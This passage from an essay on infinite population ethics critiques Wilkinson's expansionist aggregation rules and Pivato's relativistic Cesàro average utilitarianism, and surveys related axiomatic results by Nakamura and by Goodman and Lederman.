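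Wilkinson's suggested remedy comes from *Infinite aggregation: expanded addition* (2021), where he uses a similar example of a family that moves house. It compares two worlds by plotting each world's running total against the size of the region and measuring the area between the two curves. The area counts as positive where the first world is ahead and negative where it is behind. If the area grows to plus infinity, the first world is better. If it stays within fixed bounds, the worlds are equally good.

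This rule, called SE2, does not give the tie Wilkinson wants for the family's move. If the houses are one unit apart and Euclidean distances are measured from the old house, the old celebration in year n is n units away and the new one is about n + 1/(2n) units away. The world without the move therefore leads by one celebration over a distance of about 1/(2n) for each year n. The total of these distances, roughly ½(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), grows without limit, although he says it is finite. Measuring from the new house favours the move instead.

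SE2 is also meant to deal with chaos. In a talk, Wilkinson describes how small acts have large and unpredictable effects. Delaying someone by a moment can change which child they conceive, and so all of that child's descendants. Even moving a human body slightly alters the tidal forces on the Earth, which could shift the planet's position by about a metre after 170 million years and by a billion kilometres after 300 million.

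If such effects never end, the difference in value between two outcomes behaves like a random walk, a running total of independent random steps. A symmetric random walk returns to zero infinitely often, so neither world stays ahead forever, even if one of the acts saved a million lives at first. Rules that require a permanent lead would then almost never rank two real options.

Wilkinson argues that SE2 would rank them, because the area under a random walk is certain to diverge to plus or minus infinity. His reason is that the chance of finding the area within any fixed bounds falls to zero. But the area can leave every fixed bound and still keep changing sign. After n steps, its typical size is proportional to n^1.5, while the contribution of any early lead grows only in proportion to n. Later steps therefore eventually outweigh any early lead, and with probability one the area swings between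 ever larger positive and negative values. So SE2 cannot rank the outcomes in this model either. The abstract of an unpublished paper, *Chaos, add infinitum*, says that the problem can be overcome, but with "some peculiar implications about how aggregation works".

### Choosing under risk

Even where RSE ranks two worlds, it does not measure how much better one is than the other, and an agent who is unsure what an act will lead to needs that measure. One response, which Wilkinson attributes to Arntzenius, Bostrom and Meacham, is to calculate each act's expected value at each location and compare the results as if they were worlds.

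Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, objects to the location-by-location method with the example of a new energy source. It gives some people a temporary benefit, but its pollution harms everyone who lives afterwards, and the harm adds up to infinity. Nobody knows when the benefit will begin, and the later it begins, the more people enjoy it. With suitable probabilities, using the energy source has positive expected value for every person, even though every possible outcome is infinitely worse than not using it. Wilkinson rejects the method because he thinks an option that is certain to turn out worse cannot be better.

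His alternative compares the sizes of the differences between outcomes. The earlier choice was between the 4-0 life for certain and a gamble that gives the 3-2 life with probability p and otherwise a life of nothing but 1s. On average, the 3-2 life is better than the 4-0 life by half a unit a day, and the 4-0 life is better than the life of 1s by one unit a day. An expansionist rule can establish that the second difference is twice the first by ranking multiples of the differences as though they were worlds. The gamble is then better if 0.5p > 1 − p, which means p must be greater than two thirds. Value density gives the same threshold, but this method needs only a ranking of worlds.

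The method must rank the outcomes and the multiples of their differences, so it fails if chaos leaves them unranked. The location-by-location method can still give an answer then, because random effects with an expected value of zero don't change its result. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) generalise the conflict behind the energy case. They show that many alternatives to utilitarianism, and many alternatives to expected value theory, also have trouble combining two principles: what is better for everyone is better overall, and what is sure to turn out better is better.

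### How much an act can change

Bostrom holds that a person can affect only a finite amount of good or bad. If so, the differences between two options can be added in any order and observers in all frames get the same total, so much of this method is unnecessary. Wilkinson suspects that almost every real decision changes infinitely many lives, in which case the order of addition and the choice of regions both matter.

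Cosmology does not settle the question. In some versions of the standard model, the universe lasts forever in a state where random fluctuations occasionally produce life, so an agent's future light cone contains infinitely many lives. Wilkinson notes that under inflation, the theory that space expanded extremely fast very early on, the universe may be infinite while an agent can affect only a finite volume of it. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that if an agent's predictable effects are finite, which they think is approximately true, most theories allow the agent to reason as if only the affected part of the universe existed. They consider infinite predictable effects improbable but not impossible.

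RSE also depends on counting only what an act causes. Under evidential decision theory or Bostrom's class action, the actions of the agent's copies elsewhere can also count, so the worlds being compared can differ far outside the agent's future light cone. The regions could then contain an infinite difference in value from every starting point, and RSE would not rank the worlds.

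## Pivato's reply: average over people instead of volume

Unlike Wilkinson, who gives up averages and changes the regions, the economist Marcus Pivato keeps an average but divides by the number of people instead of the volume. He argues for this in *Population ethics in an infinite universe* and supplies the mathematics in *Cesàro average utilitarianism in relativistic spacetime* (2023).

### The case against dividing by volume

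Crowding more people into a volume raises its value density, even if their lives are poor. A world with one person per unit of volume, at a well-being of 10, has a density of 10, while a world with a hundred people per unit of volume, at 0.2 each, has a density of 20. Pivato regards this as a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, Derek Parfit's name for the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Averaging per person reverses the ranking, since the first world then scores 10 and the second 0.2.

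Density can also be 0 no matter how well or badly people live. This happens if an infinite universe contains only finitely many people, or if infinitely many people all live on a single plane in three-dimensional space. Pivato thinks the actual universe may be another example. If it expands forever, matter and any life that depends on it thin out towards nothing, so the growing ball consists mostly of the nearly empty far future. But if random fluctuations keep producing life there, the density might settle at a tiny non-zero value that depends almost entirely on the fluctuations and hardly at all on planets like Earth.

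His last objection is that, in general relativity, volumes depend on matter and energy. Two universes could have the same people living the same lives at the same points, and still differ in value density because their lifeless matter is arranged differently. A change that raises the value density in one could lower it in the other.

Counting people removes only part of this dependence, because distances still determine who is inside the ball. Suppose people stand one metre apart on an endless line, with well-being 1 on the left and −1 on the right, so the average is 0. If lifeless matter doubled the distances between the people on the right, every large ball would contain twice as many people from the left as from the right, and the average would be 1/3.

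### Averaging over frames as well as people

The Cesàro average of a list is the limit of the average over its first N items as N grows. People scattered through spacetime don't come in a list, and listing them by distance from a centre would give different lists in different frames. Pivato therefore combines the balls that different observers draw. He starts with a centre c and a central frame ψ, and counts a person once their whole life fits within distance r of c in at least one frame that is itself within distance r of ψ. As r grows, the balls get larger and more frames are admitted. If N(r) is the set of people counted so far and u(n) is the utility of person n's life, the value of the world is

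lim (1 / |N(r)|) Σ u(n), over all n in N(r), as r → ∞

The two Erid outcomes come out equal, because everyone in both is equally happy and it makes no difference who is counted first.

Pivato requires three things of a population:

- Mortality: every person belongs to N(r) for some r. This excludes Bostrom's person who lives forever, unless each day counts as a separate life.
- Local finiteness: N(r) is always finite. This holds in flat spacetime if lives do not overlap and each takes up at least some fixed amount of room.
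- Subexponential growth: for any fixed R, the ratio |N(r + R)| / |N(r)| approaches 1 as r grows.

The third condition, on growth, is the main reason that different observers get the same limiting average. Suppose two observers choose centres and central frames that are each at most R apart. By stage r, the second observer has counted everyone the first had counted by stage r − R, and by stage r + R, the first has counted everyone the second had counted by stage r. The sets they have counted at stage r can therefore differ only in people whom the first observer adds between stages r − R and r + R. Under the growth condition, those people are a vanishing share of the total, so the two averages have the same limit if utilities are bounded.

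If the population instead doubled whenever r increased by 1, half of the people counted would always have been added by the last such increase, and moving the centre slightly could replace a large share of the people counted. A population spread evenly over a hyperbolic plane, a surface whose area grows exponentially with distance, fails the condition for this reason.

### The distance between frames

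This argument relies on the triangle inequality, which says that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Distances between frames have to obey it too. An appendix to *Cesàro average utilitarianism in relativistic spacetime* defines the distance between two frames as the square root of the kinetic energy that an object of unit mass, at rest in one frame, has in the other. In Newtonian physics this is the relative speed divided by √2, which does obey the inequality. In relativity, with the speed of light equal to 1, it is

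δ = √(γ − 1), where γ = 1 / √(1 − v²)

and this does not. At 0.6 times the speed of light, δ is 0.5. Two such changes of speed in the same direction combine to about 0.88 times the speed of light, for which δ is 1.06, more than the 0.5 + 0.5 of the detour.

The slip matters if people are treated as points. Suppose they are spread evenly through flat spacetime. People to the right of the centre in the future, or to the left of it in the past, have utility 1, and everyone else has 0. The average calculated using δ is 0.5 for the central frame and 0.8 for a frame moving to the right at 0.6 times the speed of light.

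A natural replacement is rapidity, a measure of velocity that adds exactly over successive changes of speed in one direction. Rapidity obeys the triangle inequality, but with three dimensions of space, the number of pointlike people counted then grows roughly as r⁴e²ʳ, which violates the growth condition.

The condition holds once we account for the duration of real lives. We measure time in lifetimes, and distance in units of how far light travels in a lifetime. In a frame where a person moves very fast, their life stretches over a long path, and it no longer fits into the ball once γ exceeds about 1.4r, so faster frames add nobody. If there is one life per unit of spacetime volume and everyone is at rest relative to everyone else, N(r) contains about 4.2r⁶ people for large r, which is slow enough growth to meet the condition. This is true whether the distance between frames is rapidity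 or δ.

The number of people in N(r) grows as r⁶, but an ordinary ball in four dimensions holds a number proportional to r⁴, so almost everyone in N(r) is outside the central observer's own ball. They lie along the centre's light cones, up to a distance of about r². In the limit, three quarters of them are people whose lives cross the past or future light cone. If a civilisation spreads at half the speed of light through a universe populated everywhere, its share of the count tends to zero, so nothing that happens to its members affects the average.

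The choice of event whose light cones are used also matters. Pivato defines the kinetic-energy distance only for frames with the same event at the origin. He says that frames with other origins are unnecessary, because moving the origin is equivalent to moving the centre. This is true within one frame, but a shift of one year becomes a shift of γ years in a fast frame. As r grows, the count uses frames with ever larger γ, so no fixed R covers the change.

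The average over people can depend on the choice of origin. Suppose that everyone whose life crosses the light cones of a certain event has utility 1 and everyone else has 0. The average is 0.75 if that event is the origin, but almost 0 if the origin is a thousand lifetimes later on the same planet. Including frames with every possible origin does not help, at least if the distance between frames is defined without favouring any frame. A change of speed, a short shift of origin and the reverse change of speed add up to a very long shift, so frames with remote origins count as close, and N(r) grows exponentially again.

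If a population is thoroughly mixed on a large scale, observers everywhere still agree on its average welfare, but they also agree on its value density. The average still has an advantage where everyone is equally well off and only the arrangement of people is irregular, as on Erid.

### What the axioms say

Pivato also derives the average from general principles. His theorem covers worlds in which every reasonably simple type of life makes up a definite share of the population in the long run. It builds on a result about lists in Pivato's *A Characterization of Cesàro Average Utility* (2020), which uses four axioms:

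- If a non-vanishing share of people all have one kind of life in the first world and one worse kind in the second, and everyone else's life is the same, the first world is better.
- If a series of worlds, each at least as good as some world W, approaches a limit at a uniform rate for everyone, the limit is also at least as good as W. The same holds for "at most as good".
- People whose lives are the same in both worlds do not affect the ranking.
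- Rearranging people makes no difference if the share of the first N who move beyond place N shrinks to zero as N grows.

With a further axiom and a technical condition, comparing worlds reduces to comparing lists. A ranking then satisfies the axioms only if it compares the Cesàro averages of some continuous function of people's lives. The theorem does not determine that function, so the function could give extra weight to the badly off.

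The first axiom is deliberately weak. Many people would accept a stronger one, Weak Pareto, under which a world is better if every life in it is better. Pivato proves that Weak Pareto conflicts with ranking worlds by lists ordered by distance from a centre if the choice of centre must not affect the ranking.

His proof uses people nine metres apart on an endless line, each with 4 more units of well-being than the neighbour on the left. Everyone moves three metres to the left and loses 1 unit. Listed by distance from a suitable centre, the well-being levels change from 0, 4, −4, 8, … to −1, 3, −5, 7, …, so the world has become worse. Everyone then makes the same move twice more, losing 1 unit each time, and the world becomes worse each time. Each person is now where their left-hand neighbour began and has lost 3 units in total. But that neighbour started with 4 units less than they did, so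 every place now has an occupant 1 unit better off than the original one, and the world has become better.

Someone who thinks the same person can be identified in different worlds will say that everyone has lost 3 units, but Pivato doubts that such identities mean anything. The conflict also arises if well-being rises along the line without passing some upper limit. The Cesàro average then ranks all these worlds as equally good, even though the last is better than the first at every place. More generally, gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, … to successive people leave the average unchanged.

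### Worlds without an average

Some lists have no Cesàro average even though the utilities in them are bounded. Pivato's example begins

0, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1, …

and continues with four of each, eight of each and so on. The total returns to 0 after 3, 7 and 15 people, but it is 1 after 2 people, 2 after 5, 4 after 11 and 8 after 23. The running average therefore keeps moving between 0 and just above 1/3. Blocks of a fixed length would cause no trouble. The average fails to settle because each block is as large a share of the list as the one before it.

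In *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024) survey averaging alongside the other main approaches, including overtaking rules, hyperreal numbers and rules that focus on the worst-off. According to Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, they consider it a shortcoming of Pivato's theorem that it applies only to lists that have an average.

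Nakamura gives a new derivation for lists of generations, then extends it to all bounded lists. The derivation assumes that a list becomes better if every generation gains at least some fixed amount, that swapping finitely many generations makes no difference, and that the ranking is continuous. It also assumes that adding the same amount to the same generation in two lists doesn't change their order. The last axiom, mean consistency, compares two lists after replacing every generation after T in each list with the average of that list's first T generations. If one list is then at least as good as the other for every sufficiently large T, the original list must also be at least as good as the other original.

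The proof is short. The axioms about swapping and adding imply that transferring well-being between two generations leaves a list equally good. One can therefore even out well-being across the first T generations step by step, until only their averages are left to compare.

For lists without an average, the same axioms allow several rankings. All of them must agree with the Cesàro average where it exists, and must rank one list at least as high as another if its running total is at least as high from some point on. The running total of Pivato's example never falls below 0, so the example is at least as good as a list of zeros. The running total of a constant list of any number above 1/3 eventually stays above the example's, so the example can be no better than a list in which everyone has 1/3. These conditions don't determine whether it is better than a constant list of 1/4, because each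 of those two running totals overtakes the other infinitely often.

Nakamura's lists have a first generation and a fixed order. Applying the results to spacetime requires all observers to accept the same way of listing people, which brings back the problem of the origin.

### What the average ignores

Like density, the average is unaffected by finite changes, so saving one life does not alter it. *Evaluating the Infinite* compares averaging to putting a dark filter over a camera lens, which makes a dazzling scene visible but hides fine distinctions in the shadows.

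Unlike density, the average also does not depend on how many people there are per unit of volume. Doubling the population of every planet at the same quality of life leaves the average unchanged. If the average is 10 and the added people have excellent lives at 9, the world counts as worse. If everyone is in torment at −10, adding an equal number of people at −5 raises the average to −7.5, although every added life is bad.

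These are familiar objections to average utilitarianism for finite populations. Pivato answers that the trade-off between the number of people and their quality of life loses its meaning when the number is infinite. This overlooks the fact that one infinite world can contain twice as many people as another in every large region, a difference that density reflects. He has a better reply to a related objection, that averaging can rank terrible lives above mediocre ones. In an infinite world, this means ranking a population where nearly everyone has a good life and a small share have terrible lives above one where only that same small share have good lives and the rest have mediocre ones. Pivato does not find this ranking obviously wrong.

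People's locations also still matter. The fourth axiom allows everyone to move by up to a fixed number of places in the list, or even by an amount that grows with the square root of their position. It does not cover the room swaps in Hotel Hilbert, which can double the average from one third to two thirds.

In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, Goodman and Lederman (2024) develop a utilitarian rule that avoids this dependence on location. The rule satisfies permutation invariance, which means that rearranging the people in two worlds in the same way never changes which world is better. It also satisfies Strong Pareto, which means that one world is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

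The drawback is that some worlds remain unranked. Suppose that the people in an infinite group A are happy in one world, the people in a separate infinite group B are happy in another, and in each world everyone else's well-being is zero. Exchanging the two groups turns each world into the other, so a complete ranking would have to rank them equally. The same argument applies if one more person, from neither group, joins A. The worlds with and without that extra happy person would then both be as good as the world in which B is happy, and so as good as each other, which Strong Pareto forbids.
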